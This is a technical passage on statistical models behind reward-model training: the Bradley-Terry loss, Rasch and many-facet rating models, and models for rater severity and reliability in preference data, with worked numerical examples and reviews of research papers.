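### The reward model loss

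A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Suppose a rater chose response a over response b, and let g be the gap r(x, a) − r(x, b). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Statisticians fit such a model by maximising the probability of all the observed choices together, which is the product of the individual probabilities if the choices are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each comparison then contributes

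loss = −ln[1/(1 + e^(−g))] = ln(1 + e^(−g))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 logits above the rejected one, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen response is 2 logits behind. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and confident mistakes have much more effect than pairs the model already gets right. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the last.

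Reward modeling uses the same formula as taste tests, but its data are very different. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with the LM Arena leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, so the analysts could estimate a separate score for each. In reward modeling, most responses appear in a single pair. If each response had a separate score, the best fit would put each winner infinitely far above its loser. No comparison would link one pair to another, and a new response would have no score.

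A neural network solves this by calculating scores from features. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The final layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Shi and Sun show that if φ is fixed, the gap is

g = w · [φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)]

where w is the list of weights. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on differences between features. In practice, developers also train the layers that produce the features.

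If responses that follow the user's instructions tend to win, training raises the weights on features that indicate this. A new response with the same features then gets a high score even though nobody has judged it. Sports analysts used similar methods long before language models, predicting a new team's strength from its players or funding. Shared features link the responses, as shared opponents link the items in a taste test. But the network also gives higher scores to anything winners tend to share, such as greater length, whether or not it makes a response better.

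Training also has to prevent the network from memorising pairs, and Lambert reports that developers usually go through the data only once for this reason. InstructGPT's developers found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from each ranking into the dataset separately. They instead kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs didn't count six times as much as one with six.

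### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the data determine only the differences between scores within each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another leaves these differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The scores for each prompt thus have their own arbitrary constant, and any feature in the regression above that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

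Suppose a reward model gives 4 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem. The comparisons used to train it don't show that the tax answer is better, and the difference may reflect how the network happens to treat the two prompts. This is a problem for someone who wants to find a chatbot's worst answers or withhold every answer that scores below a fixed threshold. It doesn't matter for picking the best of several poems written for the same prompt. It also doesn't change the aim of RLHF training, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the language model writes.

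### Can a reward model recover the true scores?

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on pairwise comparisons can in principle recover the true reward up to an additive constant. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the features, that the network is suitably large and close to its best fit, and that few choices are nearly certain. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and its score gaps approach the true gaps over most of the feature space. The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs in the data. If each pair compares responses to a single prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to another.

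The result is barely informative for realistic amounts of data. If the theorem's two regularity constants are set to 1, its bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + d)), ignoring logarithmic terms, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, ten times as much data would lower the bound by about 0.1%. Reward models evidently learn much faster than the bound implies, perhaps because quality depends on far fewer features, but this faster rate doesn't follow from the theorem.

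The proof implies that very one-sided pairs are poor for measuring gaps. Estimating a probability as 99% instead of 98% changes the gap by 0.70 logits, while estimating 51% instead of 50% changes it by only 0.04.

Sun and colleagues then argue that developers don't need accurate gaps between scores. Someone who generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score will keep the same one if the scores change but their order doesn't. A reward model therefore only has to put responses in the right order. This allows a simpler method: train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

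The argument is convincing for picking the best of many responses, but less so for RLHF. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model trades reward off against distance, and stretching the rewards changes that trade-off. Stretching can also change which model has the higher average reward. A model that always writes responses worth 2 has a higher average than one whose responses are worth 0 or 3 equally often. Cubing each reward changes the averages to 8 and 13.5, so the second model looks better.

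Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced human annotators with a separate "golden" reward model and added random errors to its labels. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured how highly the golden model scored the picks. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

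The error rate in human labels may often be on the wrong side of that threshold. The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers would imply an error rate of about 16% if all pairs were equally hard and the labelers' errors were independent. The simulated annotators also made errors in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so the model performed worse under conditions that favoured it. But because the annotators were simulated, the result shows only that Bradley-Terry isn't always the best way to learn from comparisons, even when its assumptions hold.

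### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry model can compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that mixing prompts would give better data, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In one of their examples, annotators choose correctly 67.5% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt. If average quality varied as much between prompts as quality does within one, mixing prompts would double the variance in quality and raise this figure to 72.5%.

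In their simulations, reward models trained on mixed pairs did better. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs were closer to the first case, so mixing prompts could help with the pairs that developers usually collect. Mixing would also link the prompts and remove their separate constants.

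The simulation's results call for caution for two reasons. First, a program can easily score both a poem and a tax answer, but people may find it hard to say which is better. The simulation leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that only the gap between the two scores affects how often annotators err. Second, the labels depend on comparing the golden model's scores across prompts. If its developers trained it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, as is usual, the differences between scores for different prompts may be partly arbitrary. A trial with human raters would have to show that they can reliably compare responses to different prompts.

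### What the model assumes

Sun and colleagues describe assumptions that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has one true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's score and chooses the response with the higher total. The differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model.

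Giving each response a single score rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert argues in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that human preferences don't meet the conditions that would justify such a score, because they change over time, depend on context and combine several qualities. For food, however, Bradley reports that a model with such scores usually fitted well, and that when it didn't, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

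The model also assumes that the noise in a choice depends only on the gap between the scores. Suppose two copies of an essay differ only by a spelling mistake in one of them. Nearly everyone will choose the correct copy, although it is only slightly better. If 95% do, the model will put the two copies 2.9 logits apart. Two essays on different themes might differ much more in quality but split the raters 60 to 40, which the model treats as a gap of 0.4 logits. Thurstone's full equation can explain this because it includes the correlation between the impressions two essays make, which is high when the essays are nearly identical. Case V and Bradley-Terry leave this correlation out.

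Careless mistakes also break this assumption, because a rater can press the wrong button however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices are random. At a gap of 5 logits, this lowers the better clip's predicted win rate from 99.3% in the plain model to 94.4%, so a single slip has less influence on the scores.

Finally, the standard model treats raters as interchangeable. Bradley describes a test in which two judges each made 15 comparisons of roast pork from pigs raised on three different diets.

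| Diet | Wins from judge 1 | Wins from judge 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The first judge strongly disliked the pork from diet 1, while the second judge liked it best. If the judges had the same tastes, a disagreement this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The combined scores suggest that the diets make little difference, but they describe neither judge well. Analysts can add rater parameters to the model, but only if they know who made each choice.

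These assumptions are hard to check in reward modeling. Bradley could test the model because his tasters compared the same few products many times. When each pair gets one judgement and no response appears in two pairs, there are no repeated results to compare with the model's predictions.

### Ties and rankings

Raters often can't choose between two responses. InstructGPT's developers dropped these ties, which discards the information that the two responses are close. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a win for each video clip, which pulls the two scores together. They left out pairs that the rater couldn't compare.

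Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. In a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater reports a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Davidson's 1970 version makes the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to

π_A, π_B and ν√(π_Aπ_B)

where ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 1 and the responses are equally good, each outcome has a probability of one third. If A is ahead by 2 logits, A wins 66.5% of the time, B wins 9.0% and they tie 24.5%. The odds of A over B are still e² to 1, as in the original model. Bradley finds that the two methods give very similar results in practice. He also describes a version for cases where the order of presentation matters, in which the odds of the item shown first are multiplied by a constant.

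A rater can also rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. In the example with A, B and C, the original gaps give strengths of 4.5, 1.5 and 1. The rater chooses A first with probability 4.5/7 and then B with probability 1.5/2.5, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 39%. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert names the Starling models as an early example of RLHF with a Plackett-Luce loss. It is more common to split a ranking into pairs. That method treats a ranking of nine responses as 36 independent judgements, while Plackett-Luce treats it as eight successive choices.

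Raters can also say how much better one response is than the other. Agresti (1992) covers models for comparisons with categorical answers, and some reward model losses use this extra information.

### Pairwise losses in 2026

The Bradley-Terry loss is still the standard way to train a reward model on human preferences. According to Lambert's textbook, most preference tuning uses it. Lambert says in a lecture that almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected response and keeps ratings separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook published in August 2026, covers Bradley-Terry reward modeling in its RLHF chapter, followed by methods that learn directly from preferences.

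The best known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but keeps the pairwise loss. It trains the language model directly, scoring each response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) departs further from the pairwise approach because it can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response.

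Developers rely less on preferences when they can check whether an answer is right. A program can mark a solution to a maths problem as correct or incorrect, and an outcome reward model can learn from these labels without pairwise comparisons. Lambert describes preferences as most useful where there is no right answer, as with poems or tone. Many developers ask a language model to judge responses instead of training a reward model. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse than existing reward models on tests designed for reward models.

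The popularity of the Bradley-Terry loss is only modest evidence that it is the best choice, since it takes one line of code and common software supports it. Lambert notes that none of the many proposed changes has become standard, but also that companies keep most of their RLHF methods secret, so it is hard to know how closely the leading laboratories follow the textbooks.

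## The case that the two are one family of models

The arguments for ratings and for comparisons both start from the fact that raters differ in severity. A latent trait model estimates each rater's severity and subtracts it. A comparison makes the rater apply one standard to both responses, so severity cancels before anyone fits a model. On a third view, these are two ways of removing rater severity from the same underlying model, and choosing between estimating severity and cancelling it matters more than choosing between Rasch and Bradley-Terry.

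The argument dates from 1978, when Andrich derived the pairwise formula from the rating formula in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. He wrote about people who agree or disagree with statements, but the algebra also applies to raters who call responses good or not good.

### From two ratings to one comparison

Suppose a rater judges responses A and B separately and calls each one "good" or "not good". Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of "good" are θ_A − α for A and θ_B − α for B, where θ is quality and α is the rater's severity. (Both responses face the same question, so α can absorb its difficulty.) Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of a "good". If the two judgements are independent, only A gets a "good" with probability p_A(1 − p_B), and only B gets one with probability p_B(1 − p_A). The ratio of these probabilities is

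p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_B(1 − p_A)] = e^(θ_A − α) / e^(θ_B − α) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

Severity cancels because it divides the odds for both responses by the same factor. Now keep only the cases where exactly one response gets a "good". The probability that it is A is

P(A, given exactly one "good") = e^(θ_A) / [e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's strength π equal to e^θ.

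For example, the two raters described earlier have severities of 1 and −1. Response X has quality 1 and response Y has quality 0.

| Outcome | Severe rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Only X is "good" | 36.6% | 23.7% |
| Only Y is "good" | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Both are "good" | 13.4% | 64.4% |
| Neither is "good" | 36.6% | 3.2% |

When either rater labels only one of the two responses "good", that response is X 73% of the time, even though the raters' labels look very different. Bradley-Terry gives the same probability that X is preferred when X scores 1 logit higher than the other response.

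*The Key to Objective Measurement* (Masters, 2001) extends the result to scales with more categories. If a rater puts responses A and B in adjacent categories, the log-odds that A is the higher one are again θ_A − θ_B, whatever the rater's severity and the thresholds. If the ratings are two categories apart, the log-odds are twice that value. Converting all the ratings to wins and fitting Bradley-Terry treats these two cases alike, so severity no longer cancels exactly. The error can be small. With the categories "bad", "okay" and "good" and thresholds at −1 and 1, a true gap of 1 logit is estimated as 1.14 for a rater of severity 0 and 1.07 for a rater of severity 2.

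Responses that appear in several pairs cause another complication. If a rater labels three responses and calls only one "good", that response gets two wins, but both depend on the same label. Andrich notes that the simple pairwise method therefore doesn't carry over directly to larger sets of ratings, though other estimation methods should give equivalent scores. Psychometricians still use pairwise counts to fit Rasch models to ordinary ratings. Elliott and Buttery tested such methods on simulated data, found that an existing method gave biased results, and developed a new one for estimating thresholds.

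### Removing the rater by statistics or by design

Andrich also starts from Thurstone's model, which treated a rater's generous or harsh mood as part of the error. Andrich gives it a separate parameter, severity, so that a rater's impression of a response is the response's quality, minus the rater's severity, plus noise. Subtracting the same rater's impressions of two responses cancels the severity. The remaining noise in the two impressions can then be uncorrelated, which may explain why Thurstone's assumption of zero correlation worked so well.

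Andrich concludes that comparisons eliminate the rater parameter experimentally, while ratings let the analyst eliminate it statistically. Neither approach requires assuming any particular distribution of rater severities. Comparisons don't require a record of who judged what, but they fix in advance which responses the rater can be used to compare.

On this view, a yes/no rating compares a response with the rater's own standard. A rater with severity 1 calls a response "good" exactly as often as Bradley-Terry predicts that the response will beat another of quality 1. The imaginary alternative in the model by Fageot and colleagues has a similar role.

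Neither route removes differences in discrimination. If a rater has discrimination a, the log-odds after conditioning are a(θ_A − θ_B), so they still depend on the rater. Masters, like others in the Rasch school, objects to discrimination parameters for this reason.

### Does the derivation describe real choices?

Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objects that the equivalence depends on an unstated assumption about the population of raters. Jansen considers this assumption restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice, and says it seems to contradict the psychological reasoning Andrich used to support his result. Jansen therefore rejects Thurstone's model as the pairwise counterpart of the Rasch model and tentatively proposes another.

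The table above shows one reason to be cautious. The derivation uses only pairs in which the rater gives the two responses different labels, but in a real comparison the rater has to choose even when both seem good. *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*, a later paper by Andrich, deals with this by supposing that the rater reconsiders and that the two choices keep their original relative probabilities. If raters instead tossed a coin whenever both responses got the same label, the severe rater would choose X 62% of the time and the lenient rater 57%. The choices would then depend on the rater's severity, and the Bradley-Terry model would put X only 0.47 logits ahead for the severe rater and 0.30 for the lenient one.

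Thurstone's account avoids this difficulty, because the rater compares the two impressions directly and doesn't need a standard. But it changes the unit. If the noise in the two impressions is independent, their difference has √2 times the standard deviation of a single impression. A gap of 1 logit on the rating scale would then be about 0.7 logits on the comparison scale, and the better response would win about 66% of the time instead of 73%. Both formats would still rank the responses in the same order, with the gaps between them in the same proportions.

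The early evidence fits this weaker claim. Andrich describes a 1978 study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough, in which people from four communities responded to descriptions of events that require life changes. In all four groups, 51 descriptions fitted a Rasch model. Two groups of students then compared five of these in pairs. The two sets of scores matched after an adjustment for zero point and unit. This is encouraging because the groups differed in age and status, but the test covered only five descriptions, all chosen from a set that already fitted the model.

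### What the conditioning discards

Conditioning removes the absolute level of quality along with the rater's severity. It also discards the pairs that a rater labels alike, which are half of the severe rater's pairs in the table and 68% of the lenient rater's. A rater with severity 4 would label X and Y alike about 94% of the time, so almost none of that rater's labels would help to distinguish them.

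In the discarded pairs, the lenient rater calls both responses "good" 20 times as often as neither, while the severe rater calls neither "good" almost three times as often as both. With enough linkage, a many-facet model can use these patterns to estimate how severe the raters are and where the responses stand relative to their standards. An analyst who starts with ratings can therefore keep this information or condition it away, whereas comparison data already leave it out.

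### Several latent traits from forced choices

Psychologists face a similar problem with personality questionnaires, because some people agree with every flattering statement about themselves. A forced-choice questionnaire makes people pick which of two statements describes them better. This removes the effect of agreeing with everything, much as a comparison removes the effect of a rater's severity. But simple scoring of these choices gives everyone the same total across all traits, so nobody can score above average on everything.

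Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, solve this with a model known as Thurstonian IRT. As in Thurstone's model, each statement has a value to the person at the moment of choosing, called its utility, and the person picks the statement with the higher utility. As in factor analysis, the utility depends on a latent trait:

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

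where η is the person's level on the trait that statement i measures, λᵢ is the statement's loading, μᵢ is its average utility and εᵢ is noise. If statement i measures trait a and statement k measures trait b, then

P(i over k) = Φ[(μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢη_a − λₖη_b) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²)]

where ψᵢ² and ψₖ² are the variances of the noise.

The loadings let the model recover trait levels as well as differences between traits. Suppose one person is a standard deviation above average in both organisation and sociability, and another is a standard deviation below in both. Suppose also that the average utilities are equal, the loadings are 1 or −1 and the denominator is 1. Both people choose "I plan ahead" over "I enjoy parties" half the time, because only the difference between each person's two traits matters. If the first statement is replaced with "I often miss deadlines", which has a loading of −1 on organisation,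 the choice depends on the sum of the traits. The first person then picks the statement about deadlines 2% of the time, and the second picks it 98% of the time.

So comparisons can preserve the absolute level of a trait if the alternatives relate to the traits in different ways. The level is still relative to the average person, and its accuracy depends on the questionnaire's design. If every statement had the same positive loading, the model could recover only differences between traits. In simulations, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found that the estimates reproduced the true traits well when the questionnaire followed their design guidelines, but validity studies are needed to determine how well real questionnaires work.

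Unlike the usual reward model loss, Thurstonian IRT also accounts for dependencies between pairs from the same ranking when estimating the loadings. If someone ranks four statements, for example, three of the six resulting pairs include the first statement and therefore share its noise.

In these questionnaires, the latent traits describe the person choosing, whereas in most AI feedback projects the scores describe the responses. A closer parallel would be a study that used raters' choices between accurate and friendly answers to infer how much weight each rater gives to each quality.

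### One likelihood for both formats

If both formats measure the same latent quality, an analyst can fit them together. One way is to use a Rasch model for the ratings and a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons, with the same θ in both:

Ratings: ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ_A − αⱼ − τₖ

Comparisons: ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = κ(θ_A − θ_B)

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all observed ratings and choices. The analyst chooses the values of θ, α, τ and κ that maximize it. The parameter κ allows comparisons to be more or less noisy than ratings. Andrich's derivation predicts that κ is 1, and the version with independent impressions predicts about 0.7, so estimating κ from data in both formats can test these accounts.

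Researchers who study image quality use joint models of this kind. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, give each image a latent quality q and use Thurstone's Case V for the comparisons. They set the unit so that an image 1 unit ahead wins 75% of the time. A rating m relates to quality through

q = a·m + b + noise

where a stretches the rating scale to match the comparison scale and b shifts it. A third parameter, c, describes how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. The program estimates a, b, c and all the qualities together, so the noisier format automatically has less influence.

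This model can estimate the difference between items that nobody compared. Suppose responses A and B answer one prompt, C and D answer another, and comparisons within each pair put A 1 unit ahead of B and C 1 unit ahead of D. The average ratings are 5.0 for A, 4.2 for B, 3.0 for C and 2.2 for D. Since 0.8 rating points correspond to 1 unit, a is 1.25 units per point, and the 2-point difference between A and C puts A 2.5 units ahead. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this with data on people's ages in photographs, where the comparisons alone fell into disconnected groups. In reward modeling, a few ratings could likewise supply the constants that comparisons within prompts leave undetermined.

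Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated c at 1.5 for a set of 60 compressed videos and 1.24 for a large set of distorted images, so ratings were noisier than comparisons. Comparing two images was also quicker than rating one, taking an average of 3.4 seconds rather than 7.7. But c was below 1 for some other tasks, such as judging the areas of circles, and there ratings gave more accurate estimates. The researchers recommend running a pilot study in both formats, then using ratings if c is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. For AI feedback, this advice is more useful than their values of c, which come from very different tasks.

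The model has no severity parameters, so it treats differences in raters' severity as noise in the ratings, while comparisons remove these differences by design. Modeling each rater separately might therefore remove some of the extra noise in the ratings. The model also assumes that one straight line relates ratings to quality for all images. According to *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* (2018), the relationship is strongly linear but differs between contents, such as scenes. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) allows for differences between studies by estimating a separate a, b and c for each dataset. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, keeps the joint approach but replaces Thurstone's model with Bradley-Terry, partly because it is faster to compute.

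*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) combines ratings with pairwise comparisons. Viewers rate each image from 0 to −3 relative to an undistorted original, then compare only images with the same rating. These tied pairs are the ones that conditioning would discard. The researchers convert the ratings into preferences and fit them together with the comparisons using Thurstone's Case V. A feedback project with a limited budget could do the same, although the conversion loses how far apart the ratings were.

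### Where the equivalence stops

Severity cancels only if raters agree on which direction is better. Agreement is a reasonable assumption for accuracy, because nobody thinks an answer is too accurate, but people may want different amounts of detail. Andrich's later paper uses an unfolding model, in which people prefer whichever option is closer to their own ideal. Suppose a short answer is at −1 on a scale of detail and a long one is at 1. A rater whose ideal is −1 chooses the short answer 79% of the time, and a rater whose ideal is 1 chooses it 21% of the time. The rater's position cancels only when their ideal is far to one side of both answers. For example, a rater whose ideal is −5 chooses the short answer 88% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 2.

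Ratings and comparisons can agree if the model includes the rater's position. Andrich had 41 students respond to eight statements about capital punishment and then compare five of them in pairs. Between the two formats, scores for the five statements correlated at 0.98, and estimates of the students' attitudes correlated at 0.84. The 0.98 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the statements ranged from strong opposition to strong support, which makes them easy to put in order.

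The annotators' explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues suggest that the formats may also lead people to judge different things. Andrich's derivation assumes that people compare each object with a personal standard. In *The Relationship Between the Thurstonian Law of Comparative Judgment and Other Models*, Manichev, Fedorov and Bykov (2018) question whether people naturally do this. A personal standard may have several dimensions, whereas seeing two objects together narrows attention to a feature they share. Someone rating a single poem might consider its originality, rhythm and theme, but might compare two poems on the same theme mainly by their rhythm.

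If so, the two formats measure different mixtures of qualities, and no joint model with a single θ can reconcile them, because stretching and shifting the rating scale changes the distances between responses but not their order. Researchers can check for this by estimating scores from each format separately and seeing whether the two sets of scores lie close to a line when plotted against each other. They mostly do in the data from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with correlations of about 0.98 for the videos and 0.90 in absolute value for the images. But image quality is a favourable case, because viewers generally know what an undistorted picture should look like, while raters of a poem or a piece of advice have no such shared reference.

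## Harsh and lenient raters

A many-facet Rasch model has to estimate each rater's severity. In a pairwise comparison, a constant severity cancels because it affects both items equally. Raters also differ in care, taste and honesty, which don't cancel. If they differed only in severity, comparisons would be the simpler choice for producing a ranking alone.

### Rescoring OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the rating approach on data that OpenAI released with a 2020 study of RLHF for summarization. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of news articles, using 7-point scales for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems. Seventeen were versions of language models, including four trained on human feedback. The two baselines were summaries written by people and the first three sentences of each article.

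The raters agreed only moderately. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but the kappa values are low partly because raters gave 7 so often that many of their scores would match by chance.

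Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were usually harsh, while raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

Of the language models, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries of the same kind, had the highest average rating. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on similar summaries came second, and a model of the same size trained on human feedback came third. After the many-facet model adjusted for each rater's severity and thresholds, two models trained on human feedback, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent how the systems compare, and point out that harsh raters, including rater 10, had judged the model that ranked first after the adjustment.

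### Do the adjusted scores share one scale?

This would be an important result, because a developer who trusted the averages would have picked the wrong system. But it depends on comparing scores between systems, and the analysis fitted a separate many-facet model to each system's summaries, each with its own zero point. If zero is the average severity of the raters in that fit, as is usual, it can represent a different level of severity for each system.

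Suppose system P is better than system Q, but P's raters are harsher.

| System | True average quality | Average severity of its raters | Estimated quality when fitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Q | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The separate fits put Q ahead by 1 logit, although P is better by half a logit. Each fit corrects for differences in severity among the raters of one system, but neither corrects for the difference between the two groups of raters, which is what matters for the ranking.

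The problem disappears if the same people judged every system, even if they gave different numbers of ratings, because zero then refers to the same group each time. Most of the 15 raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. But the raters can't have judged 19 summaries for every one of the dataset's 639 articles, because that would take at least 12,141 ratings, almost twice the actual number. A single rater's estimated severity also varied notably between systems. Shifting zero points would produce this pattern, but so would small samples or raters who really were harsher on some systems.

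Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a version with the system as a facet, but couldn't estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one system. Adding 1 to a system's parameter and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't separate the two. An analyst could avoid this by leaving out the system facet, fitting one model to all the summaries, and averaging the estimated qualities for each system. Raters who judged several systems would put those systems' summaries on a common scale.

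Rater severity can't explain the whole change in the ranking. The researchers also fitted a partial credit model, which has no rater parameters, and that alone moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Switching from average ratings to logits matters here because so many ratings were at the top of the scale. A summary with top marks on every item has no finite estimate in a Rasch model, so a system's average logit depends on how the software handles such summaries.

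The reanalysis shows that a ranking of AI systems can depend on the statistical model an analyst fits to the ratings. It is presented as a proof of concept and doesn't establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries. An analyst could check that ranking with the same data. When one rater has scored several summaries of the same article, the analyst can convert the scores into wins and losses, which removes the rater's severity without estimating it. If the human-feedback models also led in those comparisons, the adjusted ranking would be much more convincing.

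### What a comparison leaves in

Suppose response A is 1 logit better than response B, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The table shows what different kinds of rater would do.

| Rater | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Marks both responses down by 2 logits | 73% |
| Has a discrimination of 0.25 | 56% |
| Reverses every answer | 27% |
| Picks the left-hand response half the time without reading | 87% if A is on the left, 37% if it is on the right |
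| Marks A down by 1.5 logits but not B | 38% |

Only the first rater's habit cancels out. The second rater is honest but barely notices the difference in quality. The third may have misread the instructions and be choosing the worse response each time. Showing responses in random order stops the fourth rater from favouring A or B, but it doesn't restore the lost information. Over many comparisons this rater would choose A 62% of the time, and a plain Bradley-Terry model would estimate the gap at 0.47 logits instead of 1.

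The last rater's behaviour has two common causes. One is bias for or against a group of items. A rater who dislikes long answers will mark down every long answer, and the penalty cancels when both responses are long but not when only one is. The other is severity that applies only to some kinds of fault. For example, a rater may be strict about spelling but relaxed about facts. If A has a spelling mistake and B doesn't, that strictness lowers only A's rating.

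Ratings have most of the same problems, and the basic many-facet model doesn't correct them either. But a rating form with several items makes it easier to measure severity towards particular faults. If raters score accuracy and spelling separately, an analyst can estimate each rater's severity on each item. An analyst can't tell from a single overall choice which fault decided it.

### Modelling the rater in a comparison

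Statisticians have added rater parameters to pairwise models too. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT. Rater j has a probability ηⱼ of reporting the true preference and otherwise reports its opposite:

P(j chooses A over B) = ηⱼ · logistic(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ηⱼ) · logistic(s_B − s_A)

If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If η is 0.5, the rater chooses either response half the time whatever the scores are, so those choices have no effect on the estimates. If η is 0, the rater always gives the reverse of an honest answer, and the model uses the choices in reverse. The 10% of random choices that Christiano and colleagues assumed is the same as setting η to 0.95 for everyone.

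The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, from Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, multiplies the gap between the scores instead:

P(j chooses A over B) = logistic[γⱼ(s_A − s_B)]

γⱼ is rater j's discrimination. It is higher for careful raters because, in Thurstone's terms, their impressions of the two responses contain less noise. A rater with γ near 0 is guessing, and one with a negative γ tends to choose the worse response.

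The two models describe different kinds of unreliability. A rater with η = 0.8 in Crowd-BT and a rater with γ = 0.57 in the heterogeneous model both choose the better response 64% of the time when it is ahead by 1 logit. When it is ahead by 4 logits, the first rater chooses it only 79% of the time and the second 91%. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who click carelessly and make mistakes even on easy pairs, while the heterogeneous model suits people who struggle with close calls but recognise a large difference. Jin and colleagues prefer their version partly because it extends naturally to rankings of more than two items.

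To fit either model, a program usually estimates the scores while treating the raters' reliabilities as known, then estimates the reliabilities from those scores, and repeats. Chen and colleagues also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the scores finite when the comparisons don't link all the items.

In both models, the choices alone don't determine the direction of the scale. If every score and every γ changes sign, the predicted choices stay the same. The same is true in Crowd-BT if every score changes sign and each η is replaced with 1 − η. The analyst therefore has to assume something more, normally that most raters are honest. Chen and colleagues begin by treating every rater as perfectly reliable, which they recommend when the raters are better than random on average. Otherwise, they suggest testing each rater on a few pairs with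 known answers.

A mistake about the direction would be much more damaging in a reward model, because training would then push a system towards behaviour that people dislike. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study this problem in reinforcement learning in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method jointly learns a neural reward model and a positive or negative trust value for each expert. The reward starts at zero everywhere, so at first every expert has equal influence and the majority sets the direction. The trust values then move apart as the model learns the reward. In simulations where reliable experts were in the majority, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed three existing methods on four simulated control tasks.

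### How much the rater parameters help

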